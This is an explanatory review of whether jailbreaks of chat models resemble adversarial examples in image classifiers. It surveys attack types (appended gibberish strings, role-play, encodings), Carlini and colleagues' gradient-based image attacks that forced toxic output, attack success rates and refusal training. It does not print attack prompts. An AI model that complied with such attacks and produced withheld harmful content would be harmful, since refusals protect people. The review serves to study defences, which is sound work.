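# Do language model refusals rest on brittle features, as image classifiers do?

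## Refusals, jailbreaks and adversarial examples

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer most requests and refuse some, such as a request for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, have an older weakness that looks similar. A change too small for the eye to see can switch the label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. One well-known account attributes the problem to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary pictures but that a tiny change can reverse.

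Whether that account also explains jailbreaks affects how to prevent them. If refusals rest on brittle patterns, the training methods that made image classifiers more robust should also help language models, and an attack built for one model should often work on another. There is less reason to expect either if jailbreaks are a different kind of failure.

### How a chat model writes an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, the probability of a whole text is a product of these single steps:

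P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token in a reply depends on the tokens before it, including the ones the model has just produced, so a reply that opens with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal, while one that opens with cheerful agreement is likely to go on to help.

Inside the model, each token has a list of numbers that represents it, its activation, and a stack of layers updates these lists one layer after another. The open model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block called an MLP transforms each token's list on its own. Both add to the list and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,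 a survey of research on the inner workings of models, express the activation h at layer ℓ as the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far:

h_ℓ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

A token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole request. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that activation at the final layer, so anything that influences whether it apologizes or answers must affect that activation.

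An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in that space. They can look for such a property by training a probe, a small classifier that reads it from the activations, and have done so for harmful content, among other things. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) cautions. Researchers test for use with ablation, in which they remove one component and see how the output changes. In practice, they often replace the component with a fixed list of numbers. One method in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability techniques, starts with the component's average over a dataset and then adjusts it.

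### How safety training teaches refusal

A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant. Safety training comes later, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model requests with good answers, some of them refusals, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. In preference tuning, each request comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one, and training pushes the model towards the first and away from the second. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models, mixes safety prompts into a preference stage that is mostly meant to improve reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

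Fine-tuning can use a modest amount of data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning three base models of eight or nine billion parameters on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts to study how training method affects refusal.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through its public training stages and had an automated judge mark its answers to harmful requests. On the SORRY-Bench test set, the judge found 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe, compared with 3.9% of the final assistant's. Supervised fine-tuning had already brought the rate down to 3.0%; preference tuning then raised it, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of the increase. So in this model nearly all of the refusing came from imitating examples, but the results don't show what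 in those examples the model picked up on.

Models can also over-refuse, meaning they refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both safety and over-refusal, and adds a test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques.

### A panda that becomes a gibbon

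In the classic adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to a person. The classifier GoogLeNet had labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence, but it labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to HdM Stuttgart's *Adversarial machine learning and its dangers*.

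To find the alteration, Goodfellow and his co-authors used the classifier's own gradient, which gives, for every number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. They moved all of them by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights, J the measure of error and ε the size of the step. In the panda picture ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. Changing one pixel by this amount has little effect, but a picture has many pixels and the effects add up. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the effects of its changes mostly cancel out.

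OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to optical illusions for machines, and notes that some still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. Szegedy and others had earlier found that the same altered picture often fools classifiers with a different design or different training data.

Research on images usually fixes in advance which changes an attacker may make. A typical rule, described in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lets each pixel move by at most 8/255 of its range. Whether a feature is non-robust depends on which changes are allowed, because it is non-robust only if those changes can reverse it.

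### Three kinds of jailbreak

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) count a jailbreak as successful if a model refuses a request but gives an on-topic answer to it when the attacker submits a modified version. The answer does not have to be accurate or useful. By that measure, their attacks worked on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried on the leading models of spring 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

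Most attacks fall into one of three categories. The first adds meaningless text to a request, typically a string of characters that was found by automated search and that no person would write. The second reframes the request through role-play or the kind of persuasion a con artist might use. The third puts the request in an unusual format or language, such as a text encoding, that the model can still follow. Rando and colleagues also list attacks that rely on very long inputs or many random variations, which fit these categories less neatly.

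An adversarial example is usually defined as an altered input that a person would judge the same as the original, such as the altered panda image. Jailbreaks that add meaningless text fit this definition because the request is still there in plain words. Encoded requests are harder to classify, since a person may be unable to read them but would judge them the same once decoded. Reframed requests may not fit, because a new setting sometimes changes what the person is asking for. For example, a scene in a novel may need much less detail than a set of instructions.

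### How the two subjects came together

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) applied a decade of work on adversarial examples to chat models. They first tested text attacks, using two existing search methods that could each insert up to 30 tokens into a conversation to make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an old model without safety training, but at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid such output.

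That could mean that Vicuna was robust, or that the search methods were weak. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested the methods on problems known to have solutions. They used brute force to find cases in which some short sequence of tokens would make GPT-2 produce a particular unlikely word, then ran the search methods on those cases. Any score below 100% meant that a method had missed solutions that existed. The better method solved 11.1% of the cases and the other 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, the better method solved only 30.6%. Vicuna's good results against these methods were therefore not evidence that it was robust.

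Attacks through images worked better. Some chat models accept images and convert each one into lists of numbers that enter the language model where the tokens do. An attacker can use gradients to adjust the pixels, as in the panda case. Carlini and colleagues did this with four openly available models and got the toxic output every time, with only small changes to the starting image. They conjectured that better text attacks would eventually do the same to text-only models.

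The experiment's 100% success rate supports a fairly narrow conclusion. An attack counted as successful if a chosen rude phrase appeared in the output, which is easier to check than real help with something dangerous. The results with pictures also show that some numerical inputs can override the training, but not that any sequence of words would produce the same numbers.

Automated text attacks improved, but the best defences have since improved more. In FAR.AI's tests, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while two other leading models were each broken for under $300. The tests covered whole systems, including input and output filters, so they do not measure refusal training alone.

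### What differs before any theory applies

An attacker can change an image's pixels slightly and follow the gradient to a better attack, but can't do the same with text because there are no intermediate values between tokens. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as close to random search, and note that human experts still find the strongest attacks. Failing to find a text attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists, as the tests on GPT-2 had already shown.

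The lack of agreed limits on the attacker is a more serious obstacle to applying the vision account to language models. Limits on how much an attacker can change a picture rule out trivial cases, such as replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog". With jailbreaks, developers want the model never to produce certain content, whatever the input, so researchers usually allow any input. But if every rewording is allowed, an attacker can reverse almost any cue a model could use. The term "non-robust" then loses its meaning, and the account can explain every jailbreak without predicting one. Rando and colleagues mention that researchers could set artificial limits, such as allowing only added text of a fixed length, but that the field has mostly chosen not to.

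A picture of a panda also has a true label, whereas what a model should refuse is a policy that developers change. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They call this approach brittle when the intent is unclear, but they are describing the models' behaviour, which does not establish what the models rely on. For GPT-5, the company shifted the focus of training from the request to the answer. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the new training penalises answers that violate policy and rewards safe ones for being helpful. The right response to the same request can therefore differ between two OpenAI models. Wei and colleagues also point out that an adversarial image causes an error, whereas a jailbreak draws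 out something the model can do but has learned to withhold.

Finally, a chat model writes a whole answer, whereas a classifier gives one label. Carlini and colleagues noticed that once a reply began with harmful text, the model continued in the same way without further help from the attacker. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds more points at which refusal can succeed or fail. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes training models to reason through written safety policies at this stage. Latif and colleagues switched written reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models without changing the weights. At all four sizes, the share of unsafe final answers was higher with reasoning on, in one case 40.8% against 31.7%. Whole answers are also harder to score than labels, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers commonly have another language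 model judge the answers, and many scoring schemes count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Success rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable.

### Four views and three questions

One view is that refusals rest on brittle features of the request, such as words and formats that were correlated with harmful requests in the training data, and that jailbreaks work by changing those features. A second view is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer, so it does little to stop an attack that gets past them. A third attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so changing one can disturb another. A fourth view goes back to Wei and colleagues, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes it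 up again. It attributes jailbreaks to a different kind of failure, in which the goals of training conflict or safety training does not cover everything the model can do.

Three questions divide these views.

- Does a single direction in the model's activations control refusal, or do several mechanisms share the work?
- When a jailbreak succeeds, does the model still register the request as harmful, or has the attack hidden the harm from it?
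- Do attacks carry over from one model to another, and does training on worst-case inputs make refusals sturdier, as the vision account would lead one to expect?

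## Why image classifiers are fooled: the non-robust-features account

At first, researchers mostly treated adversarial examples as flaws in the classifier. Some attributed them to the very large number of dimensions in a picture, and others to overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data that do not hold for new data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed much of the problem to the data instead. They argued that non-robust features, though invisible to people, help predict the label both in the training set and in new pictures, so a classifier trained only for accuracy learns to use them.

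On this account, the alteration that made the classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon may have added patterns that really are associated with gibbons but are too faint for a person to notice, so the classifier need not have malfunctioned.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, so the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They rescale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the dataset. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

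E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E is the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so a higher average means the feature predicts the label better.

A feature is robustly useful if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has done as much damage as the rules permit:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

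Here δ is the change to the picture. The minimum is taken before the average, so the attacker picks the most damaging change for each picture separately. If the attacker had to raise the feature by the same amount in every picture, the change would help one class as much as it hurt the other, and with classes of equal size the average would stay the same.

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying ordinary pictures, but an attacker can push its average correlation with the correct class below zero, so that it favours the wrong class.

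To make the same case for refusals, researchers would have to show that a cue predicts which requests in ordinary data are harmful, and that some allowed change to a request reverses the cue. A successful jailbreak alone does not show either.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and follow a model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers.

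Suppose a classifier can use one strong cue and a thousand weak ones. The strong cue is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Each weak cue is 0.1 in the direction of the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak cue is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only 54% of the time.

The average of the weak cues predicts the label reliably, because averaging cancels most of the noise. The average of all thousand still has a mean of 0.1 towards the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√1000, or about 0.03. The signal is about three times the noise, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

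An attacker who can shift every cue by up to 0.2 can move the mean of the weak cues from 0.1 towards the label to 0.1 against it. Their average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 at worst, so it keeps its sign and is still right 90% of the time.

The attack lowers each weak cue's usefulness from 0.1 to −0.1, so the weak cues are non-robust. The strong cue is robust because its usefulness falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which is still positive. If the attacker could shift each cue by only 0.05, the weak cues would also be robust, with a usefulness of 0.05 after the attack.

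A classifier that weighs the evidence correctly will not fall back on the strong cue during the attack. If we measure evidence by the logarithm of the odds, as statisticians do, the strong cue contributes about 2.2, while the weak cues together contribute 20 on average. The attack turns that 20 into −20, and the strong cue is far too small to make up the difference.

### Why ordinary training does not distinguish them

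Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a measure of error. In the simplest case that Ilyas and colleagues consider, the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and has this loss:

loss = −E[y · (b + Σ w · f(x))]

If we multiply this out, each feature appears only as its weight times its usefulness, E[y · f(x)]. The formula doesn't depend on whether an attacker could reverse the feature. Training therefore favours any feature that predicts the label, and a visible feature such as an ear has no advantage over an invisible pattern that predicts equally well.

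Adversarial training uses a different loss. Before each update, developers search for the allowed change that does the most harm to each training picture, and then they train on the changed pictures:

adversarial loss = E[max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

A feature that the attacker can reverse now raises the loss, so training reduces its weight.

This can reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in their model, if a classifier gets a fraction q of ordinary inputs wrong, it gets at most q × p/(1 − p) of attacked inputs right, where p is the reliability of the strong cue. With p at 90%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 9% accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data itself. A classifier can be robust here only if it ignores the weak cues, which limits its accuracy to 90%. Not every dataset has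 this conflict. Ilyas and colleagues construct one where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

Ilyas and colleagues also explain the vulnerability geometrically. They treat the pictures in each class as a cloud of points. A classifier fitted to these clouds in effect measures distance relative to their spread, so a step of 0.2 is large in a direction where the points vary by 0.1 and negligible where they vary by 10. The limit on how far an attacker can move a picture treats every direction alike. In a simple case with two bell-shaped clouds, they proved that the vulnerability comes from the mismatch between these two measures of distance. Adversarial training makes the classifier's measure a mixture of the two.

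The limit on how much an attacker may change an image is a rough approximation of what people regard as the same picture. Ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier that standard, so Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a fundamentally human phenomenon.

### A training set with the brittle features removed

Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether real photographs contain such features. Both used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing is 10% accurate.

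In one experiment, researchers tried to build a training set in which only robust features were useful. They started with an adversarially trained classifier and recorded the activations in its last layer before the decision, which are the features it uses. For each training picture, they picked a different picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's activations matched those for the original. They then gave the result the original's label. Because the starting picture was chosen at random, whatever remained of it was unrelated to that label.

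They trained a new classifier on these rebuilt pictures, with no attacks during training. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy on the normal test set. Attack size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Training of the classifier | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
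| Ordinary training on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on pictures rebuilt from a robust classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on pictures rebuilt from an ordinary classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Under the smaller attack, changing only the training data raised accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the network's design and training method are unlikely to fully explain the vulnerability.

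Training on rebuilt pictures still gave much less protection than adversarial training, and the gap looked larger in later tests. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255. Accuracy fell to 2.0% for the classifier trained on rebuilt pictures, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They concluded that the rebuilt pictures still contained non-robust features, which the new classifier had relearned. The experiment is good evidence that the data matter, but the procedure did not cleanly separate robust from non-robust features.

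### A training set that looks mislabelled

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training picture, added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary classifier assign the picture to that class, and then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels, such as a cat labelled "deer".

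They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels. There were two versions:

- With random labels, each picture's target class was a random choice. The new classifier scored 63.3%.
- With fixed labels, every picture moved to the next class on the list, so all the cats became "deer". The new classifier scored 43.7%.

Normal training scored 95.3%. On larger photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes, training with random labels scored 87.9%, training with fixed labels scored 64.4%, and normal training scored 96.6%.

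The new classifiers were trained only on photographs that a person would say were mislabelled. If the adversarial changes had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new ones would have learned those quirks and failed on real photographs. They did far better than chance, so the faint patterns added to make a cat register as a deer must also occur in real photographs of deer.

The fixed-label result is the stronger evidence, even though the score is lower. With random labels, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its new label, so the classifier has little to learn from except the faint patterns. With fixed labels, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly, because every picture that looks like a cat is labeled "deer". But a classifier that learned this rule would call real cats deer and score close to zero on the test. To get 43.7%, it must have used the faint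 patterns even though the visible content was an easy alternative.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this by scoring the same classifier against the shifted labels, which count "deer" as the correct answer for a cat. It scored only 16.2%. They also made a fixed-label set using a robust classifier instead of the ordinary one, so that the changes should contain few useful non-robust features. The classifier trained on that set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as one would expect if it had learned from the visible content.

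Other researchers have since obtained similar results. Crawford and colleagues' classifiers scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026) tried the random-label version on five collections of medical images, and their classifiers beat chance on all five. On one of these, PathMNIST, the new classifier scored 59.2%, where guessing would give 11%.

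### Did visible features leak in?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on the paper, with replies. One concern was that the adversarial changes might contain faint traces of robust features. An attack that alters a picture of a cat to move a classifier towards "deer" could make the picture slightly more deer-like, in ways a person would recognise if the changes were stronger. When labels are assigned at random, even a slight change like this creates a correlation that a new classifier can learn.

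Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this leakage could matter. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only ten provably robust features, then tested it on the normal CIFAR-10 test set. With random labels, it scored 23.5%, compared with 10% for guessing and 63.3% for the full network, so leakage accounts for a noticeable part of the random-label result. Goh notes that more complex robust features might reveal more leakage. With fixed labels, the classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, and Goh found no evidence of leakage.

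In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the concern and explained that it was one of the main reasons for building the fixed-label set. In that set, visible features are tied to the wrong answer, and a small change cannot reverse them because they are robust. The exchange does not overturn the main conclusion, but it weakens any argument that relies on the random-label figure alone. This includes arguments from the medical results, because Mouton and colleagues used random labels.

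### Why attacks transfer

Attacks often transfer, meaning they work on models they were not made for. This had been puzzling, since there is no obvious reason for different networks to make the same mistakes. But if non-robust features are part of the data, separate networks are likely to learn similar ones, and a change that reverses a feature in one network will then reverse it in the other.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on a fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier. Some designs learned much more from the set than others, and the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled those designs most often. This matches what the account predicts, though five designs is a small sample.

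In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suspected that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated statistical artefacts. To test this, they trained classifiers on relabelled pictures, where non-robust features predict the label, and tested them on rebuilt pictures, where only robust features should predict it. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than chance. On CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt from robust classifiers, the trained classifiers scored between 21% and 23% with random labels and between 11% and 14% with fixed labels. The fixed-label scores are barely above the 10% expected from guessing, but visible features should have pulled them below it. So a brittle feature may be a fragment of a meaningful one, and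 the same may be true of a cue in a request that looks superficial.

### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples do not fit the account. Nakkiran trained one classifier to attack and ten more of the same design, each from a different random start. The attack then searched for a small change that would fool the first classifier while the other ten still gave the right answer. It did this by minimising a sum:

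(loss of the attacked classifier on the wrong label) + (average loss of the other ten on the true label)

The first term rewards fooling the attacked classifier, and the second penalises any change that affects the others. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as a standard attack. Nakkiran then tried the altered pictures on a newly trained classifier and repeated the fixed-label experiment with them. In the results below, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

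| Attack | Transfer to a new classifier | Relearning: score on true labels | Relearning: score on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples rarely transferred to other networks, and a new classifier trained on them could not learn the true classes. They seem to exploit peculiarities of one network, which is what researchers had meant by a bug.

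Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples. They added that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since the examples that failed to transfer also taught a new classifier nothing useful. Both points seem right.

Another claim in the reply was that classifiers trained on the fixed-label set learn the non-robust patterns more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for the standard attack make this less certain. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the new classifier scored 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the true ones, so the visible content had more influence. With a limit on the overall size of the change, it scored 27.3% on the shifted labels and 33.2% on the true ones, so the non-robust features had more influence.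 Non-robust features were clearly useful in both cases, but whether a network relies on them more than on visible ones seems to depend on the details of the attack.

Nakkiran also built a task with no brittle patterns. The pictures are either all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule solves the task and withstands pixel changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 could flip almost any answer. Stopping the training early produced a robust network. In this task, the vulnerability came from overfitting to wrong labels. The same could happen with refusals where people disagree about what a model should refuse.

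Nakkiran also argued that the definition of non-robust features is empty, because for any robust feature one can write down a non-robust one that gives identical values on all real data, by adding a term that is zero on every real picture but changes sharply when a picture is slightly altered. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits features that combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile part. But they point out that such features could not have produced their fixed-label result, because the attack would have flipped only the useless part, and the new classifier would have learned to link the useful part with the wrong class. Their experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than their definition expresses.

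### A special case of superficial correlations

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, in another comment to which Engstrom and colleagues replied, saw the account as a special case of the accepted view that models often rely on superficial correlations in their training data and fail when those correlations change. They treated an adversarial attack as the worst possible change of this kind. They described networks that learned to classify photographs from fine detail alone, after a filter had made the pictures look plain grey to a person.

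They also warned against treating resistance to small pixel changes as general robustness. In one example, adversarial training lowered a classifier's accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a wider range of changes. They said they had focused on showing that models use patterns people cannot perceive, and that other examples of such patterns would support their case.

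Adversarial training did better in the medical study by Mouton and colleagues. On PathMNIST, it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised average accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on images with blur, added noise or similar alterations. Accuracy on altered images rose for four of the five collections. So whether adversarial training helps against a change it did not cover seems to depend on the change and the data.

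Brittle features may cause errors even on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a group of ordinary test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard models.

The broader version of the account is easier to apply to language models because it does not require a precise limit on the attacker, but it predicts less. Almost any failure on unfamiliar input could count as reliance on a superficial correlation, whereas the original account makes specific predictions about transfer and relearning.

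### Other kinds of learning

All of these experiments used supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to models that learn without labels. They tried three methods: contrastive learning, in which a model learns to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair; masked image modelling, in which it fills in missing patches; and diffusion modelling, in which it learns to remove noise.

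Li and colleagues trained a model of each type on pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then added a simple classifier on top and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on normal pictures. A score of 1 means no accuracy was lost. Their CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

| Learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 0.88 | 0.91 |
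| Contrastive learning | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Diffusion | 0.83 | 0.51 |

Robust features kept most of their usefulness across learning methods, but non-robust features did so only under supervised learning. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the network design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than "real" features of the pictures.

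The non-robust features in this test came from a supervised model, which could have biased the result. Li and colleagues therefore also extracted features from the other three types of model, and these too were most useful to the type of model they came from. The findings are compatible with the 2019 experiments, which showed only that non-robust features help a supervised classifier. But they undermine the idea that these features are in the data for any learner to find, because the goal of training affects which ones a model picks up.

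This matters for chat models because text prediction and safety training are different kinds of learning. If the image results apply to language models, the brittle features that refusals rely on could come mostly from safety training, even when the base model has a more robust representation of harm. The image experiments cannot show whether this happens.

### Telling features from bugs

By 2019 both sides agreed that some adversarial examples use non-robust features and others do not. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many there are of each. They trained four extra copies of a classifier from different random starts and averaged their outputs. For each successful attack on the original classifier, they then calculated a score:

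score = (change in the copies' output caused by the attack) ÷ (typical difference in their output between real pictures of the two classes)

A score near 1 means the altered picture affects the copies as much as switching to a real picture of the other class would, which suggests that the attack changed useful features. A score near 0 means the altered picture barely affects the copies, so the attack probably exploited a bug in one network.

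For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the mix of bugs and shared features depended heavily on how much the attacker could change. With a limit of 1/255 per pixel, the classifier still got 66.5% of pictures right, and 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Successful attacks at 1/255 therefore relied mostly on bugs, while almost all of those at 8/255 used features that the copies shared.

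The two types of attack also differed in how well they survived changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops and colour changes of the kind used in training. Afterwards, the classifier still gave the attacker's chosen label to about 95% of standard adversarial examples, but it returned to the correct label for about 86% of those made by Nakkiran's method.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model so that its error stays low even if its weights change slightly, reduced the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it did not make the classifier's useful features harder to manipulate. Adversarial training helped against bugs and also raised the average per-pixel change needed to manipulate those features from 0.013 to 0.051. A defence can therefore make a model look more robust by removing bugs while leaving its brittle features as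 they were.

The score counts any attack that affects all the copies as an attack on features, but the copies have the same design and training, so they could also have the same bugs. Crawford and colleagues partly address this by repeating Nakkiran's relearning test. A classifier trained on fixed-label pictures that the copies had resisted scored only 7.8% on the true classes, compared with 33.4% for one trained on standard adversarial examples. This supports the link between transfer and useful features, but it does not rule out other reasons similar networks might fail together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition (2025)* proposes one, the overlap of features in superposition.

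## First view: refusals rest on brittle features of the request

Safety training, like the training of an image classifier, rewards any pattern that predicts the right response. Harmful requests in the training data tend to use alarming words and cover a limited range of topics, so a model could learn to refuse based on those words and topics and still do well on new requests of the same kind. An attacker could then get an answer by asking for the same thing in different words.

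Researchers applied the vision account to text classifiers before they applied it to chat models. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained text classifiers with a method meant to filter out non-robust features. On three standard datasets, these classifiers resisted attacks better than classifiers with earlier defences, and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary text.

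### Translating the definitions

For refusals the two labels are "refuse" and "answer", so let y be +1 for a request the model should refuse and −1 for one it should answer. For a surface cue, such as a particular word, the feature f can be +1 when the cue is present and −1 when it is absent. Usefulness is still the average of y · f(x). Under attack, a rewording r takes the place of the pixel change δ, and the allowed changes are the rewordings that keep the request's meaning:

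usefulness under attack = E[min over allowed r of y · f(r(x))]

Suppose half the requests in a dataset are harmful, and a cue matches the label 95% of the time in each half. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If an adversary can add the cue to any request or remove it, y · f is always −1, so the usefulness falls to −1. Someone writing jailbreaks has no reason to make a model refuse harmless requests, so a more realistic adversary changes only the harmful half. The usefulness is then still negative, at (−1 + 0.90)/2 = −0.05.

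In practice, an attacker can't always reverse a cue without changing the request's meaning. If the attacker can do so in a fraction q of requests, whatever their label, the cue's usefulness under attack is 0.90 − 1.9q, which is negative when q exceeds about 47%. So a cue is non-robust only if people can often say the same thing without it. A word with many synonyms is probably non-robust, but the only common name for a particular drug may not be.

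Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that a model relied heavily on sentence structure, even when a change of words broke the meaning. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on synthetic facts in which each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 both when they replaced words with synonyms and when they replaced them with antonyms, which should have made the expected answer wrong. Its score fell to 0.84 with a paraphrase that kept the meaning but changed the pattern, and to 0.40 with a pattern borrowed from another type of fact. The training data made it easy to rely on sentence structure, but they also report a case study in which sentence patterns got past models' refusals.

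### Checking that the model uses the cue

A cue can predict the label without affecting the model's output. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of the word "never", which is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86) in a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another. This association alone does not show whether a classifier trained on the data uses the word.

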